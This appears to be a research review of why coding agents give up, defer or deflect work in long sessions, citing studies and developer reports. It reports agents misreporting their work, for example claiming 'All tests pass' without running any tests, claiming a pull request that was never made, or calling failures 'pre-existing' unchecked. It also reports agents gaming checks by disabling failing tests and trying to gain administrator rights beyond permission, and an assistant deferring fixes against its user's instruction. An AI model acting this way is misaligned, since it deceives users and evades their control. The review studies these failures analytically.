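When the obstacle was permanent, agents saw enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made 39 more tool calls on average, and 34% of runs used up all 80 steps. In 1.34% of runs, the agent stopped before it had seen enough evidence. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix code that it had no permission to change. By the fifth step, its edit had been refused, it had found that the administrator's account owned the folder, and it had failed to change the permissions. It kept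 trying to write to the folder, tried to gain administrator rights, and disabled the failing test before it ran out of steps.

The agent could not finish the task alone in these runs, so the right response was to stop and refer the problem to someone else. Agents were slow to do so even after dozens of failed commands, which is nearly the opposite of what the claim about forums predicts. However, models varied widely. The two GPT-5.6 models always stopped before the limit, while Kimi K2.5 reached it in more than 80% of its runs.

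Two of the obstacles were temporary and cleared after one or two retries, so handing over the task at once would have been giving up. When agents had a tool for requesting human help, they handed over the task before writing any code in ten of about 1,600 runs. Nine of the ten were by GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Distress in Gemini and Gemma

In 2025, the press reported cases of Google's Gemini models writing despairingly about their own failures during coding work and, in one case, deleting a project. Those reports are anecdotes, but Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, measured similar behaviour in nine models, including Gemini and Gemma, Google's family of open models. They gave each model a puzzle or question and rejected its answers over several turns, often with a neutral message such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Another AI model rated each response for frustration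 from 0 to 10.

The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 5 or higher for distress in more than 70% of eight-turn conversations, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth. Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed elevated distress, apologising for its "frankly astounding inability" to solve a puzzle, but it stayed coherent, while some of Gemma's replies broke down into capital letters and repeated sad faces.

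Marks and colleagues thought post-training was unlikely to have taught Gemini this behaviour, but results for Gemma complicate that view. Soligo and colleagues had base and post-trained models continue the same neutral opening of a reply. The base models of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of frustration. Post-training reduced it in Qwen and OLMo but increased it in Gemma, where the share of highly frustrated continuations rose from 2% to 6%. Post-training can therefore strengthen a tendency from pretraining, although the researchers could not make this comparison for Gemini because its base models are not public.

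The conversations resemble an unsolved support thread because the user keeps reporting that the last suggestion was wrong. Some of Gemma's replies included "I give up", but many of the puzzles had no solution, so giving up on them was reasonable. The scale measured emotional language, so a calm suggestion to ask somebody else would have scored close to zero. The low scores of Claude and GPT models therefore show that they stayed calm after repeated rejection, but not that they kept trying.

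### Changing code that already works

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 real reports of bugs that were no longer in the code. The agents could add tests or edit comments, but the right response was to leave the program itself alone. Across five models, the agents made unwanted changes in 35 to 65% of cases.

The researchers varied the instructions for two of the models. They also tested 150 cases in which an earlier patch, written by a weaker model, had failed to fix the bug properly. The table shows how often the agents left the program unchanged, which was right when the bug was gone and wrong when it was only partly fixed.

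| Instruction | Bug gone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Bug gone, GPT-5.4 mini | Partly fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Partly fixed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

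Agents sometimes edited a program even after recognising that the bug was already fixed. When told to reproduce the bug and then fix it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged in 79.5% of cases that the bug was already fixed, but left the program alone in only 65.5%, so in at least 14% of cases it acknowledged the fix and edited anyway. These figures are approximate, because an AI model labelled the acknowledgements and sometimes disagreed with human readers. Permission to make no change helped much more than the instruction to reproduce the bug. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made little difference.

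In this study, agents came closest to giving up on the partly fixed bugs. Those given only the bug report made no change in more than 70% of cases, even though the work was unfinished. They may have mistaken a bad patch for a good one. Many of the bugs were also too hard for them, since they fixed only about a quarter of the same bugs when the faulty patch was absent.

An agent that edits working code isn't acting like a helper who has run out of ideas. But these agents had not yet failed at anything, so the study doesn't show what they would do after a third failed fix. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to reproduce the bug before editing in just 42.5% of cases. Acting without checking is also common on forums, where many helpers answer without running the asker's code. If acting too soon and stopping too soon could both pass for forum habits, neither is much evidence of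 where an agent learned to behave that way.

### Postponing work to a release nobody had planned

The most detailed account of deflection is the developer report that O'Reilly published in 2026. The developer used Anthropic's Claude Cowork to plan work on an open source program and pass tasks to a second agent. The developer had no deadline and had told the assistant that every outstanding fix would go into the current release, version 1.5.6.

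Late in the work, a check found four new items, and the assistant labelled some of them "Acceptable to defer to v1.5.7". In the same message it quoted the developer's instruction not to defer anything, so the instruction was still in its context. Another time, the assistant postponed 11 of 15 findings from a code review. The next morning it proposed releasing the program with seven known bugs, citing the rule against deferral as a reason. Once it asked whether to fix two problems now or later, then recorded both as deferred in the same response.

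The developer had Cowork search about six weeks of chat history for such cases. It found more than a dozen, including five in which the assistant proposed a deferral that contradicted the instruction. This record is better than those in most developer reports, but the assistant did the counting, and nobody counted the items it fixed without objection.

These deferrals don't fit the forum script very well. The assistant had found more work when the release was nearly finished, rather than trying several fixes and failing. Its terms, such as "carry-forward", also belong more to release planning than to technical support. If it learned the habit from web text, discussions in which developers move an issue to a later version seem a more likely source than unsolved support threads. The second agent offered the same kind of deferral from a fresh context, so the habit didn't need a long conversation.

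Other developers have described agents deflecting work before starting it. In April 2026 programmers online discussed an essay by Andreas Påhlsson-Notini, who wrote that agents faced with hard constraints "start negotiating with reality" (quoted in Willison, 2026). One programmer had asked an agent to add a parameter to a function and update every place in the code that used it. The agent found 67 places and suggested changing only the function, with a note to update the rest later, which would have stopped the program from compiling.

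One participant had never seen this, and thought the reason might be that they always started a new session and had the agent write a plan first. Another had seen it in two coding tools but not in a third, although they used Claude models in all three. This suggests that the harness may matter as much as the model, but people's recollections of different tasks are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

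One anecdote from that discussion matches nearly all of the claim. A developer ran agents on long tasks under strict rules, with hidden tests they had to pass. Some agents tried to get around the tests, usually towards the end of a task. The developer recalled them reasoning roughly that they had been working for too long, so they would save the code as it was and create a ticket to fix the build. The deflection came late, on a hard task, and passed the work to somebody else. But the developer was paraphrasing from memory and gave no count.

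### Asking the assistant why, and a rule that seemed to work

When the developer in the O'Reilly account asked the assistant to explain its behaviour, it wrote that it had felt "self-imposed" pressure to provide scripts the developer could run immediately. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the process behind its output. The developer cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, in which researchers biased a model's answers and its explanations didn't mention the bias.

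To allow for this, the developer had the assistant label each statement as either something visible in the transcript or a guess about its reasons, and trusted only the first kind. The developer also gave the transcript to a new chat, which identified a broader pattern in which almost every reply ended with another action waiting for the developer's approval. The new chat may describe the behaviour more fairly because it had not written the replies, but it has no better evidence of the cause.

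The assistant agreed that "carry-forward" meant moving work to an invented release, but did it again within a day. The developer then banned closing offers such as "want me to X", but soon replaced the ban because the assistant could make the same offer in other words. The new rule begins, "End responses at the resting state, not at queued work." Under this rule, once the assistant has finished something, it must not propose next steps, announce future work or leave a task waiting for a signal, though it may still ask for direction when it needs it.

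Over hundreds of turns of planning, code review and writing, the old endings did not return. Like the instruction that worked best for Gloaguen and colleagues, the rule makes it acceptable to stop without doing anything more. But the trial was informal, and the developer had also learned to notice the pattern early and avoid it. In separate work, the same tendency had already appeared in a form the rule didn't cover.

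### Calling a failure "pre-existing"

Several programmers in the April 2026 discussion complained that agents broke their code and then described the failing tests as "pre existing". The developer with the hidden tests said the most common excuses were that a test had already been failing or that it was "flaky", meaning it passes or fails unpredictably. Another said Claude would complete weeks of work almost perfectly, then dismiss the last one or two failing tests in the same way. Claude could usually fix them when told to, so in those cases it had stopped work that it was able to finish.

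These anecdotes match the measurements by Wang and colleagues, whose ten agents ended 321 of 2,630 completed stages (about 12%) by dismissing a failed test in this way, nearly always without checking the original code. The agents included ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the strongest models available in late 2026, but the total doesn't show how much each agent contributed. The researchers report that Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview ended 46 stages on a failing test and dismissed the failure in 44 of them, checking the original code in five of those 44.

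An unchecked excuse may still be true, but agents often explained away a failing test when something was wrong with their work. In about 201 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing test, the new feature failed the researchers' hidden tests. The agent made no such excuse in 46 of the 367 stages. Even if the new feature was faulty in all 46, at least 155 of the dismissals came from stages where it was faulty. Those 155 excuses weren't necessarily false, because the dismissed test may not have been the one that would have revealed the fault.

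The existing code often contained the agent's own earlier mistakes, because nobody told it when a stage had failed. Of the later stages that failed, 73% involved a defect left over from an earlier stage. In about 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error. It repaired the error in 34 of the 50 cases where it did notice. An agent might therefore correctly say that a fault predates its latest edits even though it introduced the fault in an earlier stage.

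Agents sometimes break code that worked before. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examines 4,787 failures in which agents had submitted a request as complete. Among the first failures in a series of requests, 44.4% broke behaviour that had worked when the agent received the code, as did 29.3% of all failures. Wang and colleagues found that only 3.3% of runs with a working new feature had damaged the program's existing behaviour. The results are compatible because the higher figures are shares of failures, not of runs in which the main work had succeeded.

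*ANTE* (2026) includes an example of an agent doing the check properly near the end of a 27-step session. The agent reported that 13 tests also failed without its change, all because of network errors, and concluded that it had introduced no new failures. Agents can therefore make this comparison, although Wang and colleagues rarely saw them do it.

None of this shows that agents blame existing code more often as a session goes on. Wang and colleagues don't report dismissals by stage. Among runs in which every earlier stage had passed, they found no downward trend in success from the second stage onwards. Long sessions went badly mainly because early mistakes carried over, but agents may still have changed how they explained their failures.

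### What the closing message leaves out

In the invented session, a user who read only the assistant's final message would have had little reason to doubt its claim that the date filter was complete. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with what agents had done, using a collection of 5,851 sessions by developers working on their own projects. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical final message made four claims. On average, the messages referred to 9.4% of the actions.

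A summary has to leave most things out, so that figure alone is not a sign of dishonesty. The messages were also almost as complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code as in other sessions. But some claims had no basis in the log. One agent wrote "All tests pass." after reading and searching files but running no tests. Another said it had created a pull request, a formal proposal to add code to a project, but the log contained no such action.

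Nobody knows how common such claims are. The researchers checked 99 of them by hand and found support for 36, while an AI judge had accepted 66 of the same claims. Because the judge was so lenient, the researchers drew no conclusion from its estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support. The hand-checked sample doesn't represent messages in general either, because the researchers chose it to cover different verdicts by the judge.

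They also compared the order of actions in each message with the agent's original plan and with the log. When an agent had followed its plan, its message matched what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more its message resembled the plan instead of the log (correlation 0.55). Readers in experiments by Bower and colleagues made a somewhat similar mistake when they "remembered" familiar steps that a story had left out. But here the expected sequence came from the agent's own plan, so a help-forum script isn't needed to explain the finding. The method is also coarse because it sorts all actions into only six types.

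False claims of completion seem rarer in short tests. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small coding tasks, each with a shortcut that made the job look finished. Codex and Gemini CLI each took the shortcut and reported the job as done in 2 of 12 attempts, while most of the 14 agent configurations never did. But a configuration that did this 5% of the time would still have about an even chance of not doing it in 12 attempts. The tasks were also much smaller than the sessions in which developers complain about this behaviour.

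When agents leave information out of their reports, they usually still have it in their context. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about the failures, risks and progress recorded in 37 coding tasks. The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, but a model that read only their reports scored 52.0%. The gap remained after successful repairs. In one session, an agent discovered that a password change could crash a website for some people logged in on another device, but its reports to the user didn't explain this.

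These questions were about events in the record, which a model can look up, unlike the reasons for its own behaviour. So if an agent calls a test failure pre-existing, a user is likely to learn more by asking which command showed this than by asking why the agent said it.

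## Why might the habits appear late in a session?

Each failed attempt may make a session look more like a problem nobody solves, until the model writes the kind of ending such problems usually have. This explanation best fits the claim about forums, but no known study has tested it on failing work. Experiments do show that a growing context changes how models behave, but the content of the context, especially the model's own earlier output, seems to matter more than its length or the number of failures in it. Some of these effects would also make an agent repeat itself, which is nearly the opposite of giving up.

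### A simple model of accumulating failure

Suppose a language model has learned that there are two kinds of transcript: those in which somebody eventually solves the problem and those in which nobody does. As the model reads a session, each failed attempt multiplies the odds that nobody will solve the problem by

k = P(an attempt fails | nobody solves it) / P(an attempt fails | somebody solves it).

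If every attempt fails in the unsolved transcripts and two-thirds of attempts fail in the solved ones, k is 1.5. After n failures,

odds = starting odds × kⁿ.

The persona selection model applies the same arithmetic to characters. The table applies it to the outcome of a whole session, using invented numbers. The first results column shows a base model that starts at odds of 1 to 9, and the second shows the same model after post-training lowers the odds to 1 to 99.

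| Failed attempts | Chance that nobody solves it, starting at 1 to 9 | Starting at 1 to 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 6 | 56% | 10% |
| 9 | 81% | 28% |
| 12 | 94% | 57% |

In this example, post-training only delays the change, by about six failures. A developer who tested the assistant on three failed fixes would conclude that the habit was almost gone, but after twelve failed fixes the chance of it appearing would be 57%, about the same as the base model's after six. A habit could therefore survive post-training and appear only in long sessions.

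There is good reason to doubt the most important assumption, that post-training leaves k unchanged, because coding agents practise on tasks where tests fail repeatedly before they pass. If 95% of attempts fail even in sessions that end well, k falls to about 1.05. Twelve failures would then raise the chance from 1% to only 2%, and it would take 90 to raise it above 50%. If failures were equally common in both kinds of session, they would not change the chance at all.

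The model also counts every failure as new evidence. But an engineer learns little more from three fixes that fail because of one missing library than from the first, and a fix that reduces the failing tests from ten to two suggests that a solution is near. Finally, an assistant that had learned from forums would deflect less often than the table's percentages suggest, because many threads about unsolved problems go silent without anyone deflecting.

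A k of 1.5 is hard to reconcile with the behavior of the agents that Chen and colleagues studied, which made an average of 39 more tool calls after an obstacle had proved permanent. If only 20 of those calls were failed attempts, a k of 1.5 would raise odds of 1 to 99 to about 34 to 1, or 97%. Yet a third of the runs continued to the step limit. For these agents, either k is much closer to 1 or expecting failure doesn't lead them to stop.

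### A tested version of the odds model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a similar formula on three small models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. They filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answered questions as a particular character would, for example a psychopath or someone who believes life has no meaning. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. Their formula is

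log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am,

where N is the number of examples, b is the starting log odds, and γ, α and a are constants fitted to the data. The last term describes steering, in which researchers add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, with strength m. If α and m are both zero, this is the simple odds model, with γ equal to the logarithm of k.

The formula predicted the models' behaviour on data the researchers had not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98. As examples accumulated, the models changed slowly at first, then abruptly, and then levelled off. Steering moved the point of abrupt change without altering the effect of the examples. Lower starting odds do the same in the table above.

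However, α was greater than zero, so each new example had less effect than the one before. In the invented example, if the first failure still multiplies the odds by 1.5 but α is 0.5, a model that starts at odds of 1 to 9 needs 30 failures to pass 50%, rather than 6. One that starts at 1 to 99 needs 129, rather than 12. Post-training that only lowered the starting odds would then protect all but the longest sessions.

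The experiment supports the form of the odds model, but not applying it to failed fixes. Bigelow and colleagues measured a behaviour that the context already contained examples of. A failed test is a different kind of evidence, because nobody in the transcript has deflected yet. The examples in the experiment also all favoured the same behaviour, whereas a real session mixes failures with partial successes.

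### Where the Assistant sits inside a model

If long sessions change which character a model plays, the change might be visible in the model's internal activity. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for it in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They told each model to play 275 roles, including consultants, jesters and ghosts, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. Five versions of the instructions gave 1,200 answers per role. Another AI model checked whether each answer fitted its role, and the researchers discarded those that did not. They then averaged the model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal state, over the remaining answers for each role. They did the same for answers the model gave as its normal self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

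v = mean activations as the Assistant − mean activations across the roles.

The researchers placed a new reply on the axis by measuring how far its activations pointed in the direction v. A separate method, which looked for the main way the roles differed, found nearly the same direction. Reviewers, evaluators and consultants were close to the Assistant, while bards, hermits and ghosts were far from it.

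The axis seems to exist before post-training. The researchers took it from two post-trained models and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant end, the base models described supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, more often and religious callings less often. This is good evidence that post-training builds the Assistant partly from human characters in pretraining text.

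Lu and colleagues also found a way to hold a model near the Assistant end, which they call activation capping. Whenever the activations h fall below a threshold τ on the axis, the method adds just enough of v to bring them back up:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis and v has length 1. If the position is already above τ, nothing changes. They set τ at roughly the Assistant's usual position and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It reduced harmful replies to prompts that assigned the model a bad character by nearly 60%, without lowering its scores on four tests of ability. A model's position on the axis therefore affects its behaviour, at least for harmful requests. Nobody has reported whether capping makes an agent less likely to deflect.

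### Why the axis counts against simple accumulation

To see whether models drift during conversations, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in four settings: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and discussions about the nature of AI. In each setting, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each pairing of model and simulated user. The models moved well away from the Assistant end in the therapy-like talks and the discussions about AI. In the coding conversations, they drifted slightly but stayed within the Assistant's range.

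The researchers then tried to predict a reply's position on the axis from the meaning of the preceding user message. That meaning accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

Simple accumulation predicts the opposite. In the odds model,

log odds now = log odds before + evidence from the latest message,

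so the latest message should explain the change well. It should explain the position less well, because the position depends on everything that came earlier. The results look more like a model that responds afresh to each message. If coding agents work this way, a clear new instruction could matter more than ten earlier failures.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The researchers pooled messages from all four settings, so much of a message's predictive power may come from differences between settings rather than from anything that happened within a conversation. For example, a message about a painful childhood memory is easy to match to its setting. As Lu and colleagues point out, each user message also depends on the earlier conversation. In a coding session, the latest message may be the twelfth error report, and its wording may reflect the eleven before it.

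The study also barely covers long tool-using sessions. Its conversations had no tools and stopped after 15 turns, far short of the longest everyday coding sessions. The models replied without extended reasoning, which the researchers had switched off in Qwen, and the simulated users did not try to make every fix fail. More fundamentally, the axis measures whether a model is acting like an Assistant, and even an ordinary consultant might tell a client to contact the vendor. A model could therefore stay at the Assistant end of the axis throughout a session and still finish by deflecting.

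### Drift in real coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, covered some of this gap with 57 long Claude Code and Codex sessions donated by developers. They copied each session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so that the question could not affect the original session. For example, when asked for its favourite programming language, a model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but after a coding session it might choose Python and explain why. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched a typical assistant's style. The researchers compared these scores with those for answers given after meaningless filler text of the same length.

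In a test of 23 models on one session of 9,643 steps, 17 differed from their filler scores by at least 0.3 points when averaged over the session, and the largest drops were close to one point. Across all 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and then shrank slightly. Compaction made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.03 points over 169 cases. Text from an unrelated coding session had a similar effect to the real history, so the details of a particular session can't have mattered much.

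If persona drift makes agents deflect more, these results suggest that deflection should increase from early in a session, which is not what the claim about long sessions predicts. But the size of the drift is uncertain. In the study of all 57 sessions, the average drop was only 0.165 points according to the main judge, and other judges disagreed about whether there was any drop. The questions also told the model to set the task aside, so the answers might not show how the session affected its work. Twelve failed fixes might barely change which language a model says is its favourite but still change how it responds to a thirteenth failure. Most of the models were also reading a session written by another model.

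### When longer contexts do change behaviour

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a clearer effect of length in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models about moral dilemmas, safety or politics, gave them something to do, and then repeated the questions. They also set tasks in which the choice of tool implied an opinion. The table shows how often two of the models changed their stated position or their choice of action.

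| Activity between the questions | GPT-5, stated position | GPT-5, action | Claude 4 Sonnet, stated position | Claude 4 Sonnet, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with another model | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion by another model | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading long texts | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Researching a topic | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

Another model, Grok 4, changed its stated position on 27.2% of political questions after reading texts, the largest shift from reading. When one model tried to persuade another over up to ten rounds, stated positions moved early and then settled, but actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. The claim about long sessions depends on this pattern, in which an assistant's behaviour changes late, after its statements have settled. An agent's answer halfway through a session about whether it intends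 to finish might therefore not predict what it will do.

The largest changes came from conversations in which somebody argued for them, but an agent working on a failing test suite usually has nobody arguing that it should stop. Research, which is closer to ordinary agent work, had much smaller effects. Some of those changes may be normal variation, since a model can answer the same question differently even when nothing has happened in between. When models read conservative texts, their positions generally changed more as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, but with progressive texts most of the change came early.

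### How an early mistake can spoil a conversation

A session can also go wrong late because of something the model wrote near the start. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, divided each of 600 complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. One task was to calculate how long a boy would need to make 60 snowballs. The simulated user first said only that he was getting ready for a snowball fight, and added later how fast he worked and how fast the snowballs melted.

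In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models lost 39% of their score on average when the instruction arrived in pieces. When they received all the pieces at once as a list, they kept 95% of their score, so the wording wasn't the problem. Their best attempts at each instruction, a measure of capability, were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too soon and then keep parts of that answer when new information contradicted it.

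In a further test, the user ended the piecemeal conversation by repeating every piece in one message. Averaged over four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 76.6 with this reminder, up from 59.1 without it. But it scored 90.9, about 14 points higher still, when it received the same list with no conversation before it. Most of that 14-point difference must come from what was already in the context, including the model's own wrong answers.

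These results don't fit a gradual build-up of failure, because the loss appeared in conversations of only two turns. The typical mistake was committing to an answer too early, rather than giving up or deflecting. Early mistakes could still lead to those habits, since an agent that misreads a task in its first few steps and builds on the mistake will face a long series of failures later, with many more occasions for any tendency to make excuses to appear. The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, and coding agents often receive the whole task in the first message, so the effect may be smaller in current sessions.

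A model may also make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, an effect *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. Showing the model only its most recent turns reduced the effect, while telling it to check its own work did not fully remove it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested models on looking up numbers and adding them to a running total. The effect appeared regardless of model size but disappeared when the model reasoned before answering.

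Of the findings, self-conditioning most resembles the odds model, since each error makes the transcript look more like the work of somebody who makes errors. If it is the main reason that habits appear late, agents that reason before each step, as many current coding agents do, should mostly avoid those late habits. But the experiments measured arithmetic mistakes, and reasoning might prevent those without making an agent more willing to try a fourth fix.

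### Copying one's own earlier turns

Language models are good at continuing a pattern after a few examples, and in a long session most of the available examples are the model's own replies. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The paper found that a model writing the tenth token of a reply, for instance, gave unusual weight to tokens near the tenth position in its previous replies. As sessions grew, the share of attention given to earlier replies rose steadily, while the share given to messages from the environment hardly changed.

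The researchers compared three ways of managing the history in eight environments, including mazes, web shopping and household tasks. An agent could see the full history, only the last six rounds, or a history that grew to twelve rounds before being cut back to the latest round. They also trained two of the models to resist copying. For the same situation, they generated one action from the full history and another from a short one, then used DPO to make the second more probable. They didn't need to know which action was better, and the training adjusted only 0.4% of the model's parameters. The table gives average scores.

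| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Regular clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 59.0 | 67.4 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 47.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

Every model did better on average when it saw less of its own history. The training raised Qwen's score by about four points but barely changed Llama's. It also reduced Qwen's attention to matching positions in earlier replies by 11%, a larger drop than for those replies overall, which supports the view that copying was part of the problem. However, Wan and colleagues note that clearing the context can cause failures when a task depends on information from early in the session.

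Copying alone would make an agent persist, because an agent that has tried three versions of a fix has three examples of trying again. This could help explain why so many of the agents that Chen and colleagues studied kept attempting the impossible. But once an agent has deflected, it also has an example of deflecting to copy. That may be why the assistant in the O'Reilly account soon returned to its "carry-forward" label, although copying can't explain the similar deferral that came from a fresh context.

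In the same study, shortening the history made some agents finish too soon. These agents worked on difficult web research questions from a summary that periodically replaced their full history. They answered before reaching their step limit in 64% of runs, and these early answers scored 37 out of 100. Under the other methods, agents answered early in 25% to 31% of runs, and those answers scored 56 or more. Keeping the last six rounds alongside the summary lowered the rate to 31%. The researchers suspect that errors in the summaries misled the agents. Compaction might cause some early stops in coding sessions in the same way, much as Cognition found with a model that tracked its remaining context, and either cause could operate even when no fix has failed.

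### Settling into a familiar pattern

A model might settle into a state of its own and stay there, whereas accumulation implies that it keeps moving away from where it began. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, sometimes against a copy of themselves and sometimes against a different model. Conversations between copies began alike but moved towards a style and content characteristic of each model, whatever the topic. This happened even when the researchers removed the instruction to take sides.

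When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's usual region. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved relatively little and drew its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence.

An agentic session partly resembles a model talking to itself, since the model wrote much of the text it reads. If late deflection comes from the model settling into a pattern as it reads its own text, different models should deflect in different ways, and the frequency of deflection should level off even if fixes keep failing. The comparison has a weakness, because an agent also gets new information from error messages, which a model talking to itself does not receive.

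### Habits that pass to a different model

Most of the evidence so far doesn't show whether a late habit comes from the model or from the transcript. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, separated these two causes by changing the model partway through a series of related tasks. In one series, an agent had to buy six compatible products in six sessions, within a shared budget. The new model received the full history, including the previous model's reasoning. The researchers scored the new model's habits from 0, meaning no change from its usual behaviour, to 1, meaning a complete match with the previous model's.

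The table converts some of those results back into ordinary units for two sizes of Qwen3.5. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

| Shopping behaviour | Small model, own history | Large model, own history | Large model, small model's history | Small model, large model's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per search | 3.8 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
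| Steps where the reasoning mentions checking | 25% | 32% | 25% | 30% |
| Sessions that repeat an identical search | 8% | 48% | 18% | 38% |
| Sessions that end without a purchase | 17% | 1% | 14% | 15% |

The last row is the closest measure of giving up. The large model almost always bought something when it worked from its own history, but after inheriting the small model's history it ended about one session in seven without a purchase. Some of these sessions may have run out of steps, since the small model reached its limit in 6% of sessions. Even so, the large model was clearly able to finish and often didn't. The large model's good habit did not transfer nearly as well to the small model, perhaps because a small model can copy a longer search more easily than it can find the right product.

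The number of earlier failures does not seem to explain these effects. Models generally did better after inheriting a stronger model's history and worse after inheriting a weaker one's, and the size of the change had a correlation of 0.93 with the gap in ability between the two models. Choi and colleagues also looked only at cases where both histories had the same successes and failures in every earlier session. The changes were smaller, but the correlation was still 0.91. Under the simple odds model, equal records of failure should lead to equal expectations. The comparison is imperfect because it matched the result of each session, not the number of failed attempts within it.

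The shift also depended on how much of the history the new model could see. When the researchers removed the small model's reasoning before the swap, the large model's shift towards ending without a purchase fell from 0.80 to 0.45. When they replaced each session with a summary, it fell only to 0.64. In general, though, summaries reduced copying more than removing the reasoning did. The researchers used only open models as agents because they couldn't see the full reasoning of the leading commercial ones.

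These results suggest that in coding work, an assistant's first excuse may matter more than a later failure. If an agent dismisses a failing test without checking, the dismissal stays in the transcript as an example for every later step, and a stronger model that takes over the session may copy it. The first excuse could still have come from a forum, post-training or carelessness.

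## What else could cause the same behaviour, and how could the causes be told apart?

An assistant could give up, deflect or blame the user's setup without having learned to do so from help forums. Its developer may have rewarded short or finished-looking answers. The assistant may be keeping track of a limited budget, following instructions in its harness, imitating software teams that postpone work, or mirroring a frustrated user. It may also lack the ability to find the fault, or it may be right that the setup is broken. These causes can combine. For example, a harness instruction might trigger a habit the model learned from forum text.

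### Rewards for short or finished-looking answers

Long attempts are expensive to run, so some developers subtract a penalty for length from the reward during reinforcement learning. Whether this encourages an agent to give up depends on whether the penalty applies to failed attempts. Suppose a stuck agent has a 5% chance of success if it continues, success earns 1 point, and the penalty for the extra work is 0.1. If the penalty applies to every attempt, continuing earns 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 on average and stopping earns 0, so training favours stopping. If it applies only to successful attempts, continuing earns 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 on average, so training favours continuing.

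The small coding agent in *FrogNano* (2026) paid only when it succeeded. A solution of n tokens earned

1 − α ln(n/N)

once n exceeded a free allowance N, where α set the size of the penalty. Every failed attempt earned zero, however long it was, so the agent gained nothing by failing quickly. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) describes penalties on individual turns instead, for long responses and for certain command and tool errors. An agent could avoid some of the error penalties by running fewer commands that might fail, which could include checks on its own excuses. In research on reasoning models, *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a reward for correct answers often lowers performance, partly because the penalty does not match the difficulty of the problem.

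Rewards explain particularly well why agents call unfinished work complete. A rater who reads only the closing message would probably prefer "the filter is complete, apart from an unrelated failure" to "I don't know why this test fails". Rewards explain early stopping less well when the score comes from hidden tests.

### Limited budgets and harness instructions

Cognition's experience with Devin showed that a model can cut work short because it estimates that its context is nearly full. Some users have seen assistants give similar reasons. In *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion among programmers, one reported that Claude had begun to write things like "this has taken too many turns". If budgets are the cause, the behaviour should change with the model's estimate of its remaining budget, even in sessions where every fix has worked.

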